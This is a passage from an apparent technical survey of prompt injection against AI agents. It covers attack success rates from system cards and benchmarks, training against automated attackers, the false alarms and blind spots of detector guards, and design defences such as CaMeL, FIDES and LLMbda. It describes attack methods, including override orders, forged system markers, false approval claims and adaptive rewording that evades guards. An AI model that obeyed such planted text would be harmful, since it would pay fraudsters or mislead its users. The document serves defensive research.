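These comparisons are imprecise. A typical attempt used about four strategies at once, so other strategies in the same message may explain much of the success credited to impersonation. Skilled participants may also have favoured particular strategies. Forged reasoning ranked first, as we would expect from role confusion, but its lead was small, and most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off.

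### Results from the laboratories

Developers also publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Developers' tests differ so much that a lower percentage may not mean a safer agent. The table's results for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers OpenAI's update of 3 August.

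| Model and setting | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | Successes across 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | Success on a single attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
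| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | Attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | Average across OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |

Opus 4.6 did far better in the coding setting than when operating a graphical interface, so a company that looked only at the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of giving the model control of a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

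The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 20. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but in about a fifth of cases none did.

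GPT-5.6 Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' documents. OpenAI's two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

Safeguards around the model also make results differ. In Opus 4.6's graphical tests, they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points. The Claude Code result, no successful attacks in 720 attempts, also depended on a safeguard, the second model that reviews actions, so it does not show how well the main model would have done alone.

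Outside tests make comparisons easier, because every model faces the same attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in that competition. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The drop between the two Gemini models suggests real progress at Google, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

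### When more training attacks do not help

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks that work and then train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training on a larger collection of these attacks can make an agent less safe.

Researchers ran two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer found 4,282 successful attacks and PISmith found 7,132. The researchers then trained each model on each tool's collection of attacks, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or supervised training, which has the model imitate good examples. They tested the trained agents with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows the success rate of whichever of the three worked best.

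| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger PISmith collection was more vulnerable. Both agents in each comparison had been trained, so these results don't show that training made the models worse than they would have been without it.

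Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 tasks against 11. The other rows show differences of one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The two collections used for Llama were nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of having more attacks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages are therefore probably higher than they would be for randomly selected tasks.

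He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools kept reusing a few tricks. Once a tool has fooled an agent by saying the user's task is finished, it can collect more rewards by rewording the same claim. The agent then sees thousands of examples but learns to resist only a few methods. To test this, they used a language model to describe how each attack worked, then measured how well the methods in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this measure stopped improving early in the process.

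Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new method. It found more attacks than either of the others, and training on them produced the most robust agent in all four settings. Attacks on that agent succeeded between 2.5% and 20% of the time. This supports the idea that variety matters more than quantity, although PIPETTE's collections were also the largest.

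The complete system also trains the agent to check the latest tool output for attempts to redirect it, then confirm before acting that each planned tool call serves a goal the user has authorised. Tool output may supply information for that goal but may not authorise a new one.

He et al. applied the full training to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained on the instruction hierarchy. An automated attacker with up to 248 attempts per task succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before the extra training and on 10% afterwards. The trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the originals, so they had not become safer simply by refusing tasks.

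A stronger attacker might do much better. The automated attacker ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions designed to defeat PIPETTE. The same attacker succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against a Llama 8B model trained with Meta-SecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time on AgentDojo. Some of that difference may be due to the Llama model's limited ability to carry out the attacker's task, since the attacker succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even without a defence.

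The second check would help the purchasing assistant when an employee has asked only for a summary, because paying the supplier does not serve that goal. But if the company has told the assistant to pay approved invoices, the check would not stop it from acting on a false approval, because the payment would serve an authorised goal.

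## What detectors can and cannot establish

A guard inspects text before the agent's model reads it, so a company can add one without retraining the model. Most guards are classifiers small enough to run on every email, web page or tool result. The purchasing company could run a guard on each incoming contract and ask an employee to look at any it flags. Whether this helps depends on how often the guard is wrong and which kinds of attack it can recognise.

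### From windows to flags

A typical guard can read 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of a contract. It handles a longer document as follows:

1. Split the text into windows of at most 512 tokens.
2. Give each window a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that resembles the injections in the guard's training data.
3. Compare each score with a threshold, often 0.5, and flag the document if any window exceeds it.

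Flagging a whole document because of one window makes sense, since a single planted sentence can be enough for an attack. But each window is also another chance for a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless window with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless document of *N* windows is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p*, the false positive rate per window, is 1%, the guard will flag 12% of harmless 13-window contracts and 97% of harmless 358-window contracts. These lengths are the median and maximum in a private collection of contracts that Heimann and colleagues studied. To flag only 1% of harmless 13-window contracts, the guard would need a *p* below 0.08%. Errors tend to cluster in particular documents, so the true rate is usually lower than this calculation predicts. Still, a false positive rate measured on short texts is a poor predictor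 of the rate on long ones.

False alarms add up in the same way when an agent reads many tool results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present and gave the results to 15 guards. One guard, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the results, but 69% of the tasks had at least one flagged result and would have stopped. Another, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message saying only that a password had been updated.

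A guard that scores text in larger windows has fewer chances to be wrong, but a planted sentence then makes up a smaller part of the text being scored. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives this smaller share as a reason why defences that work on short texts may fail to detect injections in long ones.

### Eleven guards on real contracts

Heimann and colleagues published what they describe as the first false positive rates for guards on legal contracts. They tested eleven open-weight guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. All the contracts were unaltered, so every flag counted as a false alarm.

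They then inserted one clause at a time into 60 contracts from each set. Twelve of the clauses were attacks on a model checking whether the contract promised a measurable level of service, such as a minimum uptime. Two were harmless controls: an ordinary clause about how the parties should send each other notices, and a request that any AI reviewer include the agreement's effective date in its summary.

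The researchers compared each altered contract with its original because some guards' scores depended far more on the contract than on the inserted clause. For ProtectAI v2 on the private set, the choice of contract explained about 98% of the variation in scores, and the choice of clause almost none. Comparing altered contracts with unrelated harmless ones could have made such a guard look good or bad by chance.

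At their default thresholds, the worst guards flagged nearly everything. DistilBERT flagged 92.39% of the private contracts and all the public ones. The table shows some of the less extreme results. Its last two columns give results for the nine attack clauses that contain commands, after the researchers adjusted each guard's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Guard | False positives, private | False positives, public | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, public |
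|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0% | 2.04% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.63% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The last row is a baseline with no machine learning. It searches for five patterns that match stock phrases, such as orders to disregard or override earlier instructions, and has no adjustable threshold. Its 22.2% is two of the nine clauses, presumably the two that contain a stock phrase. An attacker could evade the baseline by rewording those clauses.

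No guard matched or beat the five search patterns on both false alarms and attacks caught. The patterns aren't necessarily the best choice, because Horizon Labs caught more attacks and some users would accept extra false alarms in return. Still, one would expect a trained classifier to beat five search patterns on both measures.

Horizon Labs trained its guard to find injections in documents, and this guard separated attacked contracts from their originals better than any other. On the private set, it scored the attacked version higher about 90% of the time. But when the inserted clause was harmless, it still scored the altered version higher in 83% of pairs, so a large part of its apparent skill was a reaction to any insertion.

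The same guard was the best of the 15 in Liu's tests on tool results. It raised almost no false alarms and caught 82% of the injections in one agent benchmark and all of them in another. With the false positive rate set to 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 examples from BIPIA in PIGuard's published training data. Horizon Labs's training data contained none of the benchmarks' attacks but did contain injections planted in documents and tool results. A guard's published score may therefore reflect how closely the test resembled its training data more than how the guard would handle a company's contracts.

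### Commands to the reviewer and claims about the review

Nine of the twelve attack clauses are instructions to an automated reviewer. Two openly order it to abandon its instructions and give a particular answer. One is disguised as a message from the review software, and another imitates the markers that separate the document from the instructions. A fifth looks like a drafting note left in by mistake. Two are written as contract terms that require any AI reviewer to record that the agreement promises no level of service, or to treat it as silent on the subject. The last two direct the reviewer to cite only one section as its source, or to leave the topic out of its summary.

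The other three clauses contain no commands and do not mention a reviewer, but each gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking. One states that lawyers for both sides have checked the service terms and confirmed that the contract contains no such promises. Another states that the lawyers have signed off and that nothing remains to be decided. The third states that the terms are in a separate letter and outside the scope of any review.

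Every guard failed on these three claims. The researchers first scored each claim alone, so that no surrounding text could hide it. Eight guards scored all three below the threshold. Two others flagged all three, but they also flagged nearly every harmless contract. The remaining guard, Prompt Guard 1, flagged one of the three claims when scored alone, but it flagged only 2% of the contracts into which the claims were inserted, the same rate as for the harmless controls.

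Developers did not build the guards to detect clauses like these, as Heimann and colleagues acknowledge. Guards learn from examples of instructions, and these clauses contain no instructions. Honest contracts can also contain similar statements, because lawyers do settle terms before signing and put some of them in separate letters. A guard trained to flag every such statement would raise more false alarms.

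The surrounding text also affected whether guards detected commands. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four clauses that looked most like ordinary prompt injections when they were shown alone, but it flagged those three only 2% of the time when they were inside a contract. Guards had more trouble with the five clauses written in a drafter's style. None of the guards that let most harmless contracts through recognised more than two of the five, even without a contract around them.

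### Wording or purpose

To find out what the guards were reacting to, the researchers built 504 sentences by combining five features:

- **Purpose:** one of five harmful aims, such as suppressing a finding, or the harmless request for the effective date
- **Addressee:** "you" or any AI system reviewing the agreement
- **Verb:** "must" or the more legal "shall"
- **Preamble:** none, an order to ignore previous instructions, or a standard legal phrase giving the sentence priority over other terms
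- **Topic:** one of seven contract subjects

Changing one feature at a time made it possible to measure its effect on a guard's score. Three guards scored almost every sentence near 1 whatever it contained, so their results are uninformative. For the other eight, the order to ignore previous instructions raised the average score by 0.46 to 0.90. The legal preamble had little effect on most of them, but it raised ProtectAI v2's score by 0.46, as much as the order did. Changing "must" to "shall" usually made little difference.

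Heimann and colleagues report that naming an AI system as the addressee lowered the scores of seven of the eleven guards, although it ought to raise suspicion because few contract terms are addressed to software. The drop was 0.26 for Wolf Defender but negligible for some of the others.

The guards' decisions depended much less on a request's purpose than they should have. Wolf Defender flagged harmful sentences 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones, the largest gap for any guard. Horizon Labs flagged the harmless request slightly more often than the harmful ones.

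A guard that seems to recognise an attack's purpose may recognise only its wording, in which case an attacker can evade it by rephrasing. PIGuard flagged 61% of the sentences meant to suppress a finding and at most 21% of those with any other harmful aim. The researchers then had a language model write new attacks on different topics without seeing the originals. Detection dropped sharply for PIGuard and ProtectAI v1, which had both relied heavily on the suppression sentences.

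### Large models as guards

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the guard. *PromptArmor* (2025), which shares its name with the company that attacked Vincent, describes an early version. This guard relies on the model's ability to spot text that looks like an instruction or has a malicious aim.

Heimann and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5. They asked each model to judge whether a passage was planted to manipulate an automated reader, based on whom it was aimed at and what effect it would have. Opus raised no false alarms on the private or public contracts, and it gave every contract containing a command a higher score than its original. Haiku wrongly flagged 1.67% of the private contracts and 5% of the public ones. It also flagged the harmless request for the effective date about 80% of the time, a mistake Opus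 avoided.

In a two-stage version, Haiku screened everything and Opus reviewed only what Haiku had flagged. On private contracts, this system caught 90% of the commands with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. With no false alarms in 683 contracts, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

Both models caught some of the false claims about counsel and scope, which no guard could do. They were less reliable at catching false claims than commands. Opus applied the definition of manipulation more strictly than Haiku and caught fewer claims, so in the two-stage system it would presumably overrule some of Haiku's correct flags.

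The researchers work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review, and outsiders can't check the results from its private contracts. They also wrote the main attack clauses and did not test attackers who revise a clause after seeing it fail. The good results for large models therefore apply to fixed attacks in English-language commercial contracts.

Results on web pages are much less encouraging. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 pairs of pages, identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection, usually one found on a real website. Asked to classify the pages, Haiku 4.5 flagged 67% to 71% of the harmless ones, depending on the page format. GPT-6 Astra, the best prompted model overall, flagged 14% to 15%, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%. Haiku may have done so much worse than it did on contracts because the prompt was different, or because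 web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text.

*BrowseSafe++* also tested a small guard against an attacker that adapts. The guard was trained on the paper's paired pages and placed in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 95% of the original injections. An automated attacker then rewrote each injection whenever it failed. Within eight attempts, the attacker succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 79% without the guard. Within 64 attempts, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 94%. The guard also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%. The guard slowed the attacker down, which could matter if someone is watching for failed attempts, but it did not stop most attacks.

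A model good enough to act as a guard may still need one. In 74% of the cases where a model in these tests followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page in a separate classification test. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contracts, 10 of which contain an attack, and screens them with a guard that catches 31.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard had these rates when tested against commands in the public contracts, with its threshold adjusted.

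| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | about 3 | about 7 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only about 3% of the flagged contracts contain an attack. In general, if π is the share of documents with an attack, *r* the share of attacks the guard catches and *f* its false positive rate, the probability that a flagged document contains an attack is:

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

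An employee could read the 103 flagged contracts, which might be worth the time if an attack would be expensive. Rejecting them automatically would turn away about 32 honest suppliers for every attacker.

An unflagged contract is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. Its chance of containing an attack is about 0.07% instead of 0.1%, because the guard misses most attacks. PIGuard caught only 4.63% of the commands in the private contracts, so it would probably miss all ten attacks there.

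With the two-stage system, the company could expect to catch nine of the ten attacks if they were commands like those in the study. It might have no false alarms, or up to about 40 if the true rate is near the 0.4% limit.

Nobody knows how common such attacks are in contracts, since there are few documented cases. They have been measured better in résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of résumés. The study also tested three existing guards on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. PromptArmor caught seven and Prompt Guard caught five, and about half of the résumés they flagged were harmless. DataSentinel caught 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés.

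PromptArmor and Prompt Guard scan for instructions, but most of the hidden text was invented skills and experience that would look normal in any résumé. Zhang and colleagues had more success with two tools that compare the file with the visible page. An estimated 86% of the résumés flagged by one tool, and 93% of those flagged by the other, contained hidden injections.

### What a flag cannot settle

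A flag is a reason to read the passage that caused it. It does not establish that the author meant harm, since a password confirmation or a harmless request to an AI reviewer can also set off a guard. If a guard has performed well on similar documents, the absence of a flag is some evidence that a contract contains no familiar command. It is almost no evidence that the contract's claims are true, because the guards treated false claims much as they treated harmless text.

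Better guards will probably reduce many of these errors, but they can't solve the problem of claimed approvals. Suppose two suppliers send the company identical contracts, each stating that the finance director has approved its invoice, and only one is telling the truth. A guard that reads only the contract has to treat both the same way, so it either obstructs the honest supplier or lets the false approval through. Even a guard that recognised every claim of permission would have this problem, and the guards that scored near chance on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails could not do that. This argument doesn't depend on the more general proofs about the limits of filters.

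The text itself sometimes exposes a false claim. If one clause of a contract says that no level of service is promised and another says that the supplier guarantees 99.9% uptime, a model that reads the whole contract can detect the contradiction. Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each of a reviewing model's answers against the passage it cites. But a careful liar will avoid contradictions, and the contract's text cannot confirm the finance director's approval, which would have been given outside it.

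OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point about filters that screen an agent's inputs. To catch a well-developed attack, such a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so. A developer could supply that context by giving the guard access to the finance department's records. The guard would then check the claim against evidence from outside the contract, and its answer would be only as reliable as those records.

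## Separating untrusted text from the agent's decisions by design

Training and guards both rely on a model to recognise text it should not act on. Other defences are designed to limit what outside text can influence when the model gets this wrong.

Willison proposed the basic design in April 2023, dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text, for instance to summarise it or find a date in it, but has no tools. The surrounding software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model refers to the answer by that name without seeing its contents.

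An injected command can still work on the quarantined model, but that model can't send mail or make payments, so the attacker controls only its answer. The design is somewhat like a parameterised query, because the agent chooses its actions before the untrusted text arrives.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by controlling only the quarantined model's answer. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends Bob a message. Anyone who can post in the channel might get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent would then follow its plan exactly and send the message to the wrong person.

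### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software for running programs, executes the plan and makes the tool calls.
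3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

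One of CaMeL's policies lets an agent change a bank password only if the new password came from the user. In the example with Bob, a policy requiring a trusted recipient would block the last step, because the address came from the channel.

If an employee asks the purchasing assistant for a summary of the contract, the plan fetches it, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. The table shows what happens with this request and some harder ones.

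| Employee's request | Supplier's text in the contract | Result under CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the contract | An order to approve the invoice | No payment, because the plan has no payment step |
| Summarise the contract | A false statement that the confirmation has been approved | No email, because the plan has no email step, but the summary may repeat the statement as fact |
| Pay the invoice to the account in our records | A different account number | The plan never uses the number in the contract |
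| Pay the invoice to the account in the contract | A fraudulent account number | A policy requiring a trusted account number denies the payment, and would deny an honest one too |
| Pay the invoice if the contract shows that finance approved it | A false statement that finance approved it | Depends on the policy |

CaMeL stops the first two attacks without having to recognise them, so rewording them would not help the supplier.

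In the last row, the employee's request produces a plan that pays only if finance has approved. The supplier can't add a step to the plan, but its statement determines whether the payment step runs. CaMeL can treat a tool call as depending on the condition that led to it, so a strict policy could deny the payment. That policy would also deny every other payment that relied on such a statement, even when the statement was true. To allow only approved payments, the plan would have to get the approval from a source the supplier can't write to, such as a signed message from finance.

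### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a precise name for the idea that untrusted text should not affect an agent's important actions. A system has noninterference if two runs that differ only in their untrusted text always produce the same protected actions. If *t* is the trusted input, *u* and *u*′ are two versions of the untrusted text, and *A* gives the protected actions, then:

*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′)

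If payments are the protected actions, the company makes the same payments whatever the supplier writes. This property is so strict that it rules out paying the amount stated in a contract, even when the employee has asked for that. It does not limit unprotected outputs, such as a summary.

A language model may respond differently to the same input, so the definition has to compare probabilities instead of single runs. It also has to allow for runs that never finish, for example because a policy stops them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, cover both with a property they call termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that a run finishes with the protected outcome *a*, and let *P*′(*a*) be the same probability after a change to the untrusted text. Their condition amounts to:

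Σ max(*P*(*a*), *P*′(*a*)) ≤ 1

where the sum covers all outcomes. Suppose the assistant pays the right account 80% of the time with one contract and 50% of the time with another, and otherwise stops. The sum is 0.8, so the condition holds. If the second contract instead makes the assistant pay a different account 50% of the time, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which violates it. Untrusted text may therefore cause the agent to stop but not to do something else. A supplier could still use this to hold up the company's work.

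### What CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda guarantee

CaMeL has no proof of noninterference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main property as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows and only trusted information shapes the plan. This is weaker than noninterference because untrusted text can still select a branch of the plan, as in the finance approval example.

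CaMeL's labels and policies are supposed to limit the resulting harm, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in how its interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a plan sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as depending on the balance. The variable keeps its public label, although anyone who sees it can tell that the balance is high.

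CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that runs outside the interpreter and does not track labels. Each failure can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it. Another flaw, more relevant to the purchasing assistant, is that placing an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted, so a policy might accept the supplier's account number once the plan had put it into a sentence.

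*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control, which means tracking where data came from and restricting what it may influence. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a text that combines them.

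CaMeL writes a complete plan in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. The software hides any result that would make the conversation untrusted or more confidential. The planner can pass hidden results to tools by name, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a restricted form, such as a yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. A single yes or no has no room for an injected command, so a policy may accept it. That is reasonable for a meeting, but if the question is whether finance has approved an invoice, a dishonest supplier could get paid by inducing a false "yes".

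LLMbda, from Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can copy a conversation, process untrusted text in the copy and then discard the copy, so a developer can build the two-model pattern but doesn't have to. The proof of noninterference covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and it applies to the same interpreter that runs the agents.

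LLMbda also has an operation called endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. For example, a program might endorse a quarantined model's choice from a short list of email categories. Endorsement weakens the guarantee about untrusted data, but Garby and colleagues proved that it does not weaken the guarantee about secrets.

| System | Property | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Enforces control-flow integrity and a policy at each tool call, without a proof | The user's request is trustworthy, the labels and policies are correct, and the interpreter tracks every dependency |
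| FIDES | Enforces a policy at each tool call, and has a proof that it can prevent secret data from flowing directly into public places | The labels and policies are correct, developers have correctly listed what each tool reads and writes, and the model always gives the same output for the same input |
| LLMbda | Has a proof of termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference | The labels are correct, sensitive tools check them, the program contains all its tools and data sources, and nothing endorses untrusted data |

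The FIDES proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because full noninterference would have prevented the agent from using almost any public tool after reading a secret. The assumption that the model is deterministic is also unrealistic, since language models usually vary their outputs. LLMbda's assumption about tools may also fail in practice, because real tools connect to banks and mail servers that the proof doesn't cover.

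### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, while FIDES carried out 21 with its policies off and none with them on. Two of the researchers' choices make that last result less impressive. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew exactly where attacks would appear. They also excluded three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted. The cases excluded across all their tests included actions that the policies permitted, such as posting a Slack message without a link, so the result of zero means only that no attack broke the policies.

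The ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks with no attack, averaged over the benchmark's four settings. FIDES completed 50% with its policies on. An ordinary agent with the same policies completed 42%, because a single untrusted email made its whole conversation untrusted.

CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss in completed tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), they found that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kinds CaMeL aims to stop succeeded. The agent with CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens.

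Later tests found larger losses. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In at least 22 cases the plan failed to do what the user wanted, so a better model would probably help. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced task completion more than any other defence. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than simpler defences, partly because writing a program takes longer than choosing a tool.

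Garby and colleagues measured the effect of CaMeL's policies by running it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies on and off. They also compared it with RANDORI, an agent they had written in LLMbda.

| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
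| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's policies stopped every attack but prevented the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do. Even with the policies off, about 1% of attacks or fewer succeeded. In two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that no sensible plan would include, so the two-model pattern was usually enough without the policies.

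RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies. It practises its plan in a simulated environment with harmless tool results and corrects any mistakes before running the plan on real data, so a model never has to repair the plan after reading untrusted text. The plan may also mark untrusted data as trusted when the user's request seems to require it.

The comparison somewhat favours RANDORI, because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With only 16 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points or more, so small differences mean little. Endorsement explains part of RANDORI's advantage, but even without it, RANDORI completed more tasks than CaMeL did with its policies enforced.

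### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request, and RANDORI endorsed the contents and paid. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the attack but could no longer pay genuine bills from a file.

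Garby and colleagues call this a semantic limit of information-flow defences. The genuine and fraudulent bills come from the same file and have the same label, and the user has authorised payment in both cases. The bills differ only in their content, which the labels do not record.

Garby and colleagues support this limit by observing that four independent systems (RANDORI, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT) were left with the same few cases. But by their own account, only RANDORI and CaMeL failed on the payment task. CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT shared a failure on a travel task, where the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. Both cases depend on what the text means, but quoting a bad review is much less serious than paying a fraudulent bill. The argument about identical labels is better evidence for the limit than the number of systems.

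The limit applies to defences that consider only where text came from. If the employee had named the payee and a maximum amount, the assistant could have rejected a bill that didn't match.

Open-ended requests can also defeat the two-model pattern. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. With CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a plan that had a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select among them. The plan was complete before the agent read the file, as the pattern requires, but it gave the attacker access to all the tools.

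Ma and colleagues found that it is generally risky for a user to let a document determine which action an agent takes. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests of this kind, and at most 63.9% of the time on other kinds.

### False values, misleading summaries and wrong labels

An attacker can also do harm without changing which tools the agent calls. If the payment policy checks the account number but not the amount, a supplier can inflate its invoice and the payment will go through. A stricter policy could compare the amount with the purchase order, but whoever writes the policy has to think of this in advance.

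Summaries are harder to protect. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague. One of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent would send it to the colleague as planned. A policy could also require the text of the message to be trusted, but that would block every summary of outside email. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded misleading text from its aims.

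Another weakness is that a proof about how labels spread does not help if the first label is wrong. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, so if an employee pastes part of a supplier's contract into a request, the software labels the supplier's words as the employee's, and the privileged model reads them. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the version of FIDES offered to developers treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

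### Agents that call other agents

A company might divide its work among several agents, with one assigning tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL on each agent doesn't secure the whole system.

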